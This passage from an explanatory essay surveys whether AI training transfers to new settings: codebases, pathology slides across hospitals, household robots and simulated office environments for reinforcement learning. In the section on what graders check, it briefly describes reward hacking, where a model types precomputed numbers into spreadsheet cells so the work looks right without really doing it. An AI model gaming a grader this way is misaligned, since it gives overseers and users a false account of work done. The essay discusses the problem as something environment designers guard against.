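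Tests also help, because an agent can delete a line, run them and see within minutes whether anything breaks, whereas a carpenter has to cut an actual board. A developer can also add a test that includes an old file, so that it fails if the next contributor, human or AI, breaks the convention.

These records have gaps. OpenAI notes that bug reports and pull requests often grew out of long exchanges between people, so the description of a problem, the code that solved it and the tests do not always match. The records may also be getting less detailed. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Reviewers' comments are one place where people explain why a change is wrong for a particular project, and there will be fewer of them to train later tools on.

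### What the code does not show about its users

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address on how to gain confidence in software, Shaw (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing context: implicit context, which could in principle be inferred from other information, and tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often aren't conscious of. Models learn from records, which contain only what she calls the "digital shadow" of either kind.

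Her clearest example is an old case of a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. The written requirement was that the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, which speeds up the reaction. The engineers who wrote the requirement had used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure inside the reactor, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of the valve. So the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

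A tool that had read the whole repository might have found nothing wrong, because the code did what the programmers thought the requirement meant. Any test they wrote would probably have contained the same mistake. A model that had learned some chemical engineering might have noticed the phrase was ambiguous, but would have had to ask the engineers which meaning they intended.

Wider access would help more in another of Shaw's cases. A developer at a semiconductor company changed some measurements that his program collected for its own use. Colleagues elsewhere complained because their software had come to depend on those measurements. Nobody had documented this dependence. An AI tool limited to his repository could not have found it, but one that could search the whole company's code might have.

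Shaw also reports that researchers at a 2026 conference had used AI to reconstruct the structure of programs from their code. She says the AI largely succeeded at this but mostly failed to recover the ideas behind the structure. In her keynote, she makes the stronger claim that only people can create such abstractions for complex systems, but she offers no measurement to support it. Her examples also don't show how often software fails because this knowledge is missing.

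### Whether the barrier will last

Programming tools will probably gain much of the context they now lack as they read more of a project's history and keep notes from one task to the next. A backwards-compatibility rule, for example, need not remain an obstacle if a bug report explains it. The habit of looking up why a line exists before deleting it would also be useful in any other project.

The studies so far don't prove that this is happening. Developers seem to gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but the models have become more capable in general as well as better at finding things out. The weak result in old repositories suggests that some obstacle remained in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly uneven results from the company's own work. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to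 four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. In a breakdown by type of task, the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and they do not separate the effect of unfamiliar code from that of difficult code.

Knowledge of what users need will probably remain a problem for longer, because much of it never enters the repository. Some of it is in other systems that a company could give the tool access to. For the rest, somebody has to ask the reactor's engineers what they meant, and the engineers may not realise that the phrase has a second meaning until somebody asks.

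## New laboratories and new homes: whether training carries over

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, once had dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected AI to take a long time to match people. When the others asked what it would struggle with, she said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, an immune cell that swallows microbes and dead cells, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

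Patel (2025) tells the story in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* because he thinks the reply overlooked what makes human workers valuable. He doesn't deny that someone could train such a classifier. But it would learn what macrophages look like given the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and a small task in the next laboratory would need separate training. He argues that training for each task wouldn't be worthwhile, whereas a person can learn the task from a few words of correction or from experience.

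His argument depends on step 4, that what a system learns in one place does not transfer to the next. A system might need separate training at every site, it might be able to handle a new site after training at enough different ones, or it might need both that variety and a few examples from the new site. Studies of pathology slides and household robots help distinguish these possibilities, although none tested the biologist's macrophages.

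### How a laboratory changes an image

Tissue cut a few thousandths of a millimetre thick is almost colourless under a microscope, so a technician usually stains it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide. Even when the disease is the same, a thicker slice or a longer time in the dye gives a darker image, and scanners differ in how they record colour and in how much tissue each pixel covers.

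Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) isolated these effects in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*. They cut 30 neighbouring slices from one tumour of each of 14 types and sent one slice of each tumour to each of 30 British hospital laboratories. Each laboratory stained its slices by its usual method and returned them, and the researchers scanned them on three makes of scanner. When they plotted the colours, the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by hospital. Images from one make were much alike, while those from another varied widely.

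Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, whose results appeared in 2017 and 2019, were contests to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that the slides came from five Dutch medical centres. Three used the same model of scanner, and the other two each had a different one. The slides were collected long before today's large models, but researchers still use them to test whether a system has learned to recognise cancer or the hospital a slide came from.

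### Hospital signatures in large pathology models

Developers train the large models, called pathology foundation models, on up to millions of slides without diagnosis labels. The model learns to turn each small square of a slide, called a tile, into a long list of numbers that describes it. A hospital that wants to detect a particular cancer can then train a small classifier on those numbers, which takes far fewer labelled slides than training a model from scratch.

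A model trained on slides from many laboratories can still pick up the differences between them. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual training methods teach a model to capture any difference between images, including a scanner's tint. Phikon-v2, a model from 2024, is a strong example. Filiot and colleagues used a program to sort its descriptions of the Camelyon tiles into groups, then compared the groups with the true labels on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. The groups scored 0.46 when compared with the medical centre each tile came from, and 0.00 when compared with whether the tile contained cancer.

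Kömen and colleagues tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as types of tissue and cancer. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, the hospital that a tile came from could be identified from the models' numbers with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers also gave each model a robustness index, which is higher the more the tiles that the model describes most similarly tend to share a diagnosis rather than a hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the study, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69, so variety seems to help, though it has not solved the problem. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that makes such models and promotes its newest one partly on its robustness.

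A model can recognise the hospital without causing harm, but errors can arise when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the classifier's training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of tiles from two hospitals, and 90 per cent of the tiles from the first show cancer but only 10 per cent of those from the second do. Using only the hospital, the classifier would label nine out of ten tiles correctly. But it would miss nearly every cancer at the second hospital, and its rule would be useless at a third. BIFOLD describes a classifier that made this kind of mistake, confidently labelling a clearly malignant tile as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

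*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) had already reported the same pattern in ten models. When classifiers got a tile's cancer type wrong, they were confusing the tile with tiles of another type from the same medical centre.

### How much accuracy a new hospital costs

These tests show that the weakness exists, but a hospital would want to know how many diagnoses it affects. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers to choose among 14 diagnoses of sarcomas, which are rare cancers of soft tissue and bone, and of growths that resemble them. All 835 training slides came from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in London. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 280 other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions. They used the same make of scanner throughout. The table shows accuracy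 averaged over the 14 diagnoses. The last column shows whether results on the outside slides improved significantly after the researchers added 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the training.

| Model | Slides from the training hospital | Slides from many hospitals | Did 121 more varied slides help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | Yes |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | No |
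| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | No |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | Yes |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | Yes |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | No |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | Yes |

The researchers trained ResNet50, an older kind of image network, directly on the slides, without any broader training in pathology. Its performance fell by 35 percentage points on slides from other hospitals, while that of the foundation models fell by between 6 and 18. Every classifier learned its 14 diagnoses from the same slides, so this difference is good evidence that broad training carries over, though not completely.

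Staining may not explain the whole loss. The outside slides came from the archive of the London hospital, a specialist centre, and doctors elsewhere had probably sent them there because they found the cases difficult. The patients also differed. The loss varied by diagnosis, and the classifiers still recognised synovial sarcoma well, for instance, but did poorly on nodular fasciitis, a harmless growth that can look like cancer.

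The 121 extra slides average fewer than two per institution, so they add a little variety rather than a set of local examples. They helped the four models that had lost most. They also increased the training data by about 14 per cent, which could have helped by itself. However, three of the models then did slightly worse on the London hospital's own slides, which suggests that the variety made the difference.

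Another of the team's experiments is closer to what the biologist could do in her own laboratory. They trained classifiers on only a few slides from the London hospital and tested them on other slides from the same hospital. With one training slide for each diagnosis, 14 in all, the classifier built on TITAN was right more than 75 per cent of the time. With eight for each, the classifiers built on most of the foundation models passed 80 per cent. All the models did better when the training and test slides were scanned on the same make of scanner.

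So a laboratory that starts with a general model may need dozens of its own examples where it would once have needed hundreds or thousands. That is much less work than Patel's phrase "custom training pipeline" suggests, although the examples still take work to prepare. At least three specialists reviewed every case in this study, with the help of molecular tests.

### Correcting colours and matching scanners

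Adjusting every image to a common colour standard, to reduce differences between laboratories, can make a classifier perform worse. *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer* reports a test on 289 cases from the German city of Erlangen, using classifiers trained on other collections. Colour correction lowered the average AUC ranking score from 0.753 to 0.701 with one foundation model and from 0.761 to 0.688 with another. One likely reason is that the correction also alters details of the tissue in the image, a weakness that Chai and colleagues note in the older methods.

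Kömen and colleagues had more success. They found that correcting the colours, or adjusting the model's numbers afterwards to remove differences between centres, considerably reduced the errors caused by the hospital's signature, though neither method eliminated them. A hospital that relies on colour correction would therefore have to check that the correction helps with its own slides and task.

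Choosing the most accurate model does not reliably solve the problem either. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* simulated changes in staining to test many classifiers that detect a genetic feature of tumours, and found that accuracy was a poor predictor of stability. One classifier ranked in the top three for both, even though it used a foundation model that is rather sensitive to staining. The final stage of training can evidently compensate for some of the foundation model's weaknesses.

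Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) changed that last stage in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*. They first measured the problem in classifiers that predict how patients with bowel cancer will fare. For each of 2,875 patients, a British laboratory had prepared and scanned one slide, and a Norwegian laboratory had prepared another and scanned it on five scanners. Classifiers built on six of the eight foundation models gave matching predictions for 90 to 93 per cent of pairs of images from the same patient. For the other two models, the figures were about 86 and 80 per cent. A patient's prediction could thus change because of who scanned the slide, though the British and Norwegian slides were different slices of the tumour, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the tissue.

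The researchers then trained the classifiers on images of the same slide from several scanners and added two penalties to the usual one. Training minimised

L = L_task + λ₁·L_match + λ₂·L_score.

Here L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions. L_match is high if the classifier treats the same spot of tissue differently on two scanners, or treats different patients' tissue as alike. L_score is high if its final score for a slide changes with the scanner. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much consistency counts, and accuracy falls if they are too large, which makes sense because a classifier that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless.

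With suitable weights, agreement rose above 95 per cent for the six better models. The researchers repeated the exercise on a different task, predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Virchow2's accuracy improved the most, with its AUC rising from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83 to 97 per cent. The method used no labelled examples from the test patients. But the slides used for development included images from the same five scanners, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work with an unfamiliar scanner.

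Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Waiv, adjusted the foundation models themselves. The average robustness index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. After the adjustment, Phikon-v2 grouped the Camelyon tiles by cancer (0.67 on the index of matching) and hardly at all by medical centre (0.01), although none of the five Dutch centres had contributed to the adjustment. This is the best evidence from pathology that training can make a model insensitive to the signature of a hospital absent from its training data.

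It is weaker evidence about diagnosis. The company says performance on other tests rose by 43 per cent, but that figure comes from the models' rankings. The average score over 63 tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting survival, rose only from 54.9 to 56.6. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how accurate a particular prediction remains at a new hospital. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a separate paper, cites an independent comparison of foundation models in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

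### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Patel makes the same argument about robots. A person can quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so he thinks the hardware is good enough and the problem is how the AI learns. He writes that because no AI learns as people do, developers have to go into "a thousand different homes" to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, had already tested how many homes a robot's training data must cover for the robot to work in a new home. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's model, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms and four cameras. The company recorded about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in about 100 homes, but these recordings made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, including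 arms fixed in place in homes and laboratories, and from pictures and text on the web.

Given a command such as "place the dishes in the sink", the model first writes itself a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the cup", and then works out the movements. Black and colleagues express this as

π(a, s | o, c) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, c),

where o is what the robot's cameras and joints report, c is the command, s is the smaller instruction and a is the next series of movements. The movements depend on the command only through s. The advantage of this split is that each half can learn from different material. A picture from the web can help the model recognise a cup or decide what to do with it, and a fixed arm in a laboratory can teach it how to grip one.

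To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained versions of the model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so versions with more locations had more variety but no more data. The researchers tested each version in mock rooms new to the robot, on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting items in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The score was roughly the share of steps the robot completed. Average performance generally improved with more locations.

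They also trained versions with recordings from the test rooms themselves. This is the comparison that bears most directly on step 4.

| Household recordings from | With the other training data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 104 other locations | About as good as training in the test rooms | Much worse |
| The test rooms | The standard for comparison | Significantly worse |

A robot that had never seen the test rooms did about as well as one that had practised in them. A robot that practised in the test rooms but lacked data from other places and other machines did significantly worse. For these chores, that broader data mattered more than knowing the room.

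The experiment also gives some evidence that skills transfer between quite different kinds of training. When the researchers left out the data from other robots, the robot did significantly worse at the chores. Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the robot then did much worse when someone asked it to pick up a kind of object missing from its robot training. With the web data, it had apparently learned from captions and photographs what some of these objects were.

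Patel presumably didn't mean the thousand homes as a count, and the true number is hard to state. The figure of 104 leaves out the homes where the company recorded only fixed arms, which covered a wider range. Every version that had the other training data was also trained on recordings from those homes, so even the version with three locations was trained on data from more than three homes. Patel is right that the company had to collect data in a great many places, which no human cleaner has to do. But once it had, the next home needed no separate training.

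The company tested its own model, mostly in rooms it had set up for the purpose. It also tested the robot in three real homes, with ten attempts at each task, and reports that the robot succeeded consistently and that the mock rooms were a fair guide to its performance in real homes. Results from an outside group in cluttered homes full of children would be stronger evidence. The model also dates from April 2025, so its failures are weak evidence of what robots can't do now.

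The chores were also simple. The robot could do each in two to five minutes, and putting half the dishes in the sink earned a score of about 50 per cent. More importantly, the chores required almost no knowledge of the household. Dirty dishes go in the sink in every home, but clean ones go wherever the family keeps them. A robot couldn't learn which cupboard holds one family's mugs by training in other people's kitchens. It would have to open the cupboards and look, or ask somebody.

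### Which version of step 4 survives

The results from broadly trained systems are evidence against the claim that every site needs separate training. The foundation models kept most of their accuracy at other hospitals, and the robot gained little or nothing from practising in the rooms where it was tested. The claim does fit ResNet50, which was trained on data from only one hospital and did badly elsewhere.

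The robot is the clearest case in which variety was enough. For diagnosis, the evidence points to variety plus a few local examples, but it is incomplete. Chai and colleagues showed that more varied slides help some models, and separately that a few slides from one hospital help a lot. To compare the two, researchers would have to leave one hospital out of the training, then add ten of its slides, then fifty, and measure the accuracy there each time. They would also need slides with folds, bubbles and blurred patches, since a collection that experts have selected and checked probably has fewer of these flaws than a hospital's everyday slides.

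Robots and pathology classifiers differ partly in how accurate they must be to be useful. A robot that leaves one dish in seven on the counter is still useful, and it can see the dish and try again. A classifier that gets one diagnosis in seven wrong, as the best ones did on slides from many hospitals, would need a pathologist to check it. If hospitals could accept that error rate, people would say that variety in training was enough for pathology too.

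Both cases also involve doing the same job at a new site, which is the easiest kind of transfer. We can't tell from a robot's success in a new kitchen whether practice at one office task helps with another.

The biologist could probably get a usable classifier by labelling a few dozen dots and training on top of a general model, if her stain resembles those in the model's training data. Patel does not say what stain she uses, and research laboratories use many that are rare in hospitals. The labelling would be worthwhile if she had thousands of dots to sort. But Patel also says that people do a hundred things a day that call for judgement, and that these change from day to day. For a question that comes up only once, labelling even fifty examples is too much work, and she would want a system that could learn from being told what she is looking for.

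## Simulated workplaces built to train AI, one kind of job at a time

A classifier for the biologist's dots gives one answer per picture, but an analyst who builds a financial forecast takes dozens of steps in Excel, and her finished workbook doesn't show them. Developers teach a model this kind of work by letting it practise the steps in training environments. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), published by Epoch AI, draws on Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Coding and mathematics came first, but office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, has become one of the main areas of growth.

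### One spreadsheet task, step by step

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Spreadsheet-RL* how they trained a small language model on spreadsheet tasks. Extending a company's accounts five years ahead and working out whether its income will cover its loan payments each year would go through the same stages.

To build a spreadsheet task, the designer needs an instruction, an unfinished workbook and a correct finished version hidden from the model. Chi and colleagues started from an online Excel help forum. An AI coding agent read the questions and replies and produced the finished workbooks. After automatic checks, 18,855 discussions yielded 5,928 tasks, without help from human experts.

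The model works in a real copy of Excel. It sends a command to find a heading, read a block of cells or fill a column with a formula, and gets the result before choosing the next one. It attempts the same task several times, each time in a separate copy of the workbook so that one attempt can't overwrite another. The attempts differ because a language model generates its words partly at random.

When an attempt ends, the grader opens the workbook, recalculates it and compares certain cells with the correct version. The attempt scores 1 if they all match, allowing for small rounding differences, and 0 otherwise.

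A training procedure then changes the weights by comparing attempts at the same task. If r_i is the score of attempt i and r̄ is the average score, it uses the difference

A_i = r_i − r̄.

(The full method, called GRPO, usually also divides by the spread of the scores.) If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average score r̄ is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The procedure makes the choices in the successful attempts slightly more probable and those in the failed attempts slightly less probable. It can't identify which step decided the outcome, so a pointless step in a successful attempt also becomes more probable. These errors average out only over many attempts.

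If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent. With 64 attempts, it is about 73 per cent.

Chi and colleagues raised the share of tasks their model solved in a standard spreadsheet test from 12.0 to 23.4 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came before any training, from better instructions and better spreadsheet tools. Training then raised the score from 19.3 to 23.4 per cent and about halved the number of rounds of commands the model needed. The model has only 4 billion weights, so its final score is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

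### What the designer has to include

The designer of a simulated workplace has to decide whether a forecast workbook contains a wrong figure from last year, whether any colleague knows the interest rate, and whether the model may ask her. If the environment has no colleague, the model can't learn when to ask one.

Designers also have to decide what the grader checks. If it compares only the numbers in the cells, a model can work them out elsewhere and type them in. The forecast will look right, but it won't change when the interest rate does. Chi and colleagues' grader can also compare formulas when a task calls for it. Scoring well without really doing the task is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as a top requirement. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such loopholes.

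Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for this kind of training, said in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that the cost of running a simulation is often the main limit on its realism. He gave the example of a customer-service agent that searches a database. If the designer knows what the agent will need, a small mock database can replace one with millions of records. This saves computing, but the agent gets no practice at finding the right customer among several with the same name.

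In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much such choices matter, although they tested agents rather than training them. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and had two experienced professionals choose the files for each of eight tasks. The experts chose a median of nine files, while employees in some of the jobs could see 775. Three recent agents met 76.7 per cent of the grading criteria with the experts' files and 68.0 per cent with everything the employee could see. Once the agents had found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both settings, but they found it less often when all the files were visible.

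Switching from one expert's selection of files to the other's also changed the score by 6.6 percentage points on average. On one task, the agents did worse with either expert's selection than with the full set. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out records needed to make sense of the others, much as an experienced builder forgets to mention guide holes. These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company. But if tidy files make a test easier, they probably also train agents less well in how to search.

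Designers of simulated workplaces can deliberately keep some of the disorder of real ones. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts shop with more than 2,500 linked records, including incomplete entries and conflicting timestamps. The shop's search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, it received exactly ten, the earliest from 18 November, and treated the list as complete. A model trained in this shop can learn to request more results.

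### Prices and scale

Most of the figures in the table come from Barber and Denain's interviews, but the price of a simple website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The computing cost is an estimate by Mechanize, which sells environments and so has an interest in making tasks look cheap compared with the computing they use.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
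| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Computing used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Supplier's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use by one developer | Four to five times the ordinary price |

Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if all of it went to tasks. Computing costs far more, with OpenAI projected to spend about $19 billion on it for research and development in 2026.

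Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies selling environments. (This Patel is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) They report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent. A developer pays for each copy once and can reuse it to train later models.

### Why a task must be replayable

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a training task must have a result that a grader can check and must also be "grindable", meaning that many agents can attempt it from the same starting point without affecting the outside world or each other. He thinks the second requirement partly explains why AI has improved more slowly at using websites than at coding, even though it is usually easy to check whether an online order went through.

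A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository and ask each to add the same missing feature. This wouldn't work with Amazon's live checkout, because Amazon would detect and block the agents. Even if it didn't, prices and stock would change between attempts, so the agents would not face the same task.

| Task | When the result is known | Can many agents start from the same point? |
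|---|---|---|
| Add a feature to a program | Within minutes, by running tests | Yes, in copies of the repository |
| Order an item from a live shop | At once | No |
| Order an item from a copy of the shop | At once | Yes, but they learn only what the copy contains |
| Win a court case | After months or years | No |
| Build a profitable business | After years | No |

Patel expects the problem with shops to fade as AI systems become good enough at coding to build copies of the websites. Court cases are harder to replay. A designer could use old cases and treat the verdict as the correct answer, but the record only covers the judge's response to the arguments the lawyers made. To score a different argument, the designer would need another model to predict the judge's response, and training would then favour arguments that model scores highly. Some parts of a lawyer's work can be replayed, such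 as finding a relevant precedent or noticing that a deadline has passed.

Starting a business has the same difficulty over a longer period. A simulated founder could practise making forecasts or building a website, but the customers' reactions would come from whoever wrote the simulation. A real founder gets one attempt, in a market that will be different for the next founder. With only one attempt, the average score equals that attempt's score, so the formula above gives A = 0 and the weights don't change. Other training methods compare a single result with a prediction, but they need a lot of earlier experience to make it.

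Some tasks are expensive to repeat. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of one biological experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, and each attempt might take hours.

### When purpose-built training pays

Building an environment for a task is worthwhile if

N × v > F,

where N is the number of times the task recurs in the same form, v is the saving each time and F is the cost of building the environment and training in it. The saving has to be measured against what a general model could already do without the extra training, and after paying for someone to check the work.

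Consider an environment for resolving disputed invoices in one accounting program. The prices below come from the table of reported costs, but the quantities and savings are only illustrative. A copy of the program costs $20,000, and the designers write 500 tasks at $1,000 each. Training on each task uses $2,400 of computing, so

F = $20,000 + 500 × ($1,000 + $2,400) = $1.72 million.

If the trained model saves $2 per invoice, it has to handle 860,000 invoices before the developer breaks even. That would take 43 years at one firm with 20,000 disputed invoices a year, but only about five months if a hundred such firms used the same program.

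Transfer effectively raises N. Suppose the training also helps in other accounting programs but saves only $1 per invoice there. If a thousand more firms of the same size use those programs, together they save $20 million a year. The developer can then afford to build an environment that would never have paid for itself through savings at the original firm alone.

Using AI to build training environments lowers the cost of making them. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds simulated businesses, with tasks whose results a program can check. For coding, Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that searched 450,000 proposed changes to public programs and turned 21,336 of them into tasks. In another process, a language model plants bugs in working code for other models to find. Cheap copies of websites may be worth little, however. One researcher told Barber and Denain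 that many of those on offer were too buggy to be useful.

In the invoice example, if AI cut the cost of the program copy and the tasks by 90 per cent, F would fall by only about 27 per cent, to $1.25 million, because training would still cost $2,400 in computing per task. The single firm would need about 31 years instead of 43. A smaller model or a shorter training run would cost less but might not learn as much.

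A supplier who bills twice is a problem that comes up perhaps once a month at one firm, so nobody would build an environment just for that. But a designer could invent a thousand suppliers with different bad billing habits and use them to train a model to compare each new invoice with the old ones.

### Whether the spending shows that models generalise poorly

In his December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel treats this industry as evidence that AI systems learn poorly. He argues that teaching models Excel and web browsing beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AI with human-like abilities is not close. People don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use. They do take Excel courses, but these contain far fewer than 5,928 exercises.

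He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) compares the industry with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. AI companies now pay doctors and other experts for examples of their reasoning, pay suppliers for simulated software, and train models on the results. Millidge thinks covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. The effort required suggests to him that current models lack the "critical core of learning" that human-level AI would need, and it made him expect such AI slightly later. Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence.

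An expert system needed somebody to state the rules, whereas an expert who helps build a training environment only has to set tasks and recognise good results. This difference matters for tacit knowledge because a bookkeeper who can't say why an invoice looks wrong can still mark it as wrong. But somebody still has to prepare tasks for each new kind of work, unless skills carry over from other environments.

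According to Patel, developers are betting that training on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce a general ability to keep working on an open-ended problem for weeks, despite mistakes and ambiguity. On this view, a spreadsheet environment is useful even for jobs that involve no spreadsheets. Patel says whether this will work is an open empirical question. He sees a hint that it might not in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If training on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, it may not prepare the model to build a company either. But Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about the length of a model's input, not kinds of work.

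A more modest defence does not depend on wide transfer. Even a model that learned quickly would take some time to learn Excel, and repeating this for every customer would be wasteful. A developer can instead teach the skill once and copy the weights. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on the particular company. In the formula, N is very large for Excel but very small for one laboratory's slides.

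The purchases alone don't show who is right, because a developer would buy environments for common software whether its models generalise well or badly. Patel adds that a company expecting to automate AI research soon would have no need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides, but such a company might want the income from selling slides in the meantime. The amount of training each new kind of work requires would be better evidence. If the hundredth office program takes as many tasks as the first, Patel and Millidge are probably right. If it takes only twenty, the comparison with expert systems is misleading. AI companies don't usually publish such figures.

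### Training on some kinds of work and testing on others

Two smaller experiments give some evidence of whether training carries over to other tasks. Chi and colleagues trained their model only on forum questions about using Excel, then tested it on 1,660 tasks based on professional work in finance, supply chains, human resources, sales and real estate. Mehta and colleagues trained a much larger open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 tasks in their simulated computer-parts shop. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and another language model scored the answers against experts' criteria. They then tested the trained model on other groups' benchmarks.

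| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel forum questions | Beginners' finance | 15.6% | 29.3% |
| | Advanced finance | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| | Supply chains | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| | Human resources | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| | Sales | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| | Real estate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Customer support at the simulated shop | New tasks at the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| | Customer service for other retailers | 68.7% | 76.1% |
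| | 108 long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The spreadsheet model roughly doubled its success rate in finance. In the other fields, the percentages imply that it went from 5 solved tasks to 21 out of 540, a large relative gain that still left most tasks unsolved. In real estate it solved one of 89 tasks both before and after training. All these tasks also use Excel, so the results show that practice with a tool carries over to other trades that use it, but not that the model learned anything about a trade such as human resources.

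The test with 32 applications is harder to explain that way. It includes grading students' assignments and managing servers, which have little to do with selling computer parts. After training, the model took more steps on average, which Mehta and colleagues interpret as more thorough exploring and checking. It also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 tasks on all three tries, up from 10. We'd expect this if it had learned general habits, such as checking a result before reporting it.

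Mehta and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to the realism of their training environment, but they work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. They trained only one model, once, and did not compare their environment with a simpler one, so practice on almost any long task with software tools might have helped as much.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. The researchers trained agents in some environments and tested them in others. Agents did better when their training environments gave them more information to process and required more planning, and realism was not the main factor. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared them for SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, better than the more realistic household simulation ALFWorld did. For developers who don't know where a model will be used, the paper recommends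 choosing environments that are rich in information and require planning, and varying the details slightly.

Transfer can also fail between similar kinds of work. The small model trained in *AgentMercury*'s simulated businesses improved in seven of eight office domains it had not trained on. In the eighth, labeled CSM (presumably customer service management), its score fell from 9.2 to 5.6. A supplier interviewed by Barber and Denain said that mathematics tasks carry over to other abilities less well than other tasks do, but this was an impression, not a measurement.

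These results count against a strict version of step 4, since practice in one simulated workplace can improve a model's work in quite different ones. But most scores were still low after training, and the tests themselves used simulated or prepared tasks. Researchers could measure how much an office environment teaches about office work in particular by training two copies of a model for equally long, one in a simulated firm and the other on puzzles such as Sokoban, and then giving both the same month of invoices from a real accounts department.

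## An AI running a small shop

Since early 2025, researchers have tested AI systems at running a small retail business, both in simulation and in practice. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI safety, built the simulation, Vending-Bench. It then helped Anthropic put Claude in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

### The office shop

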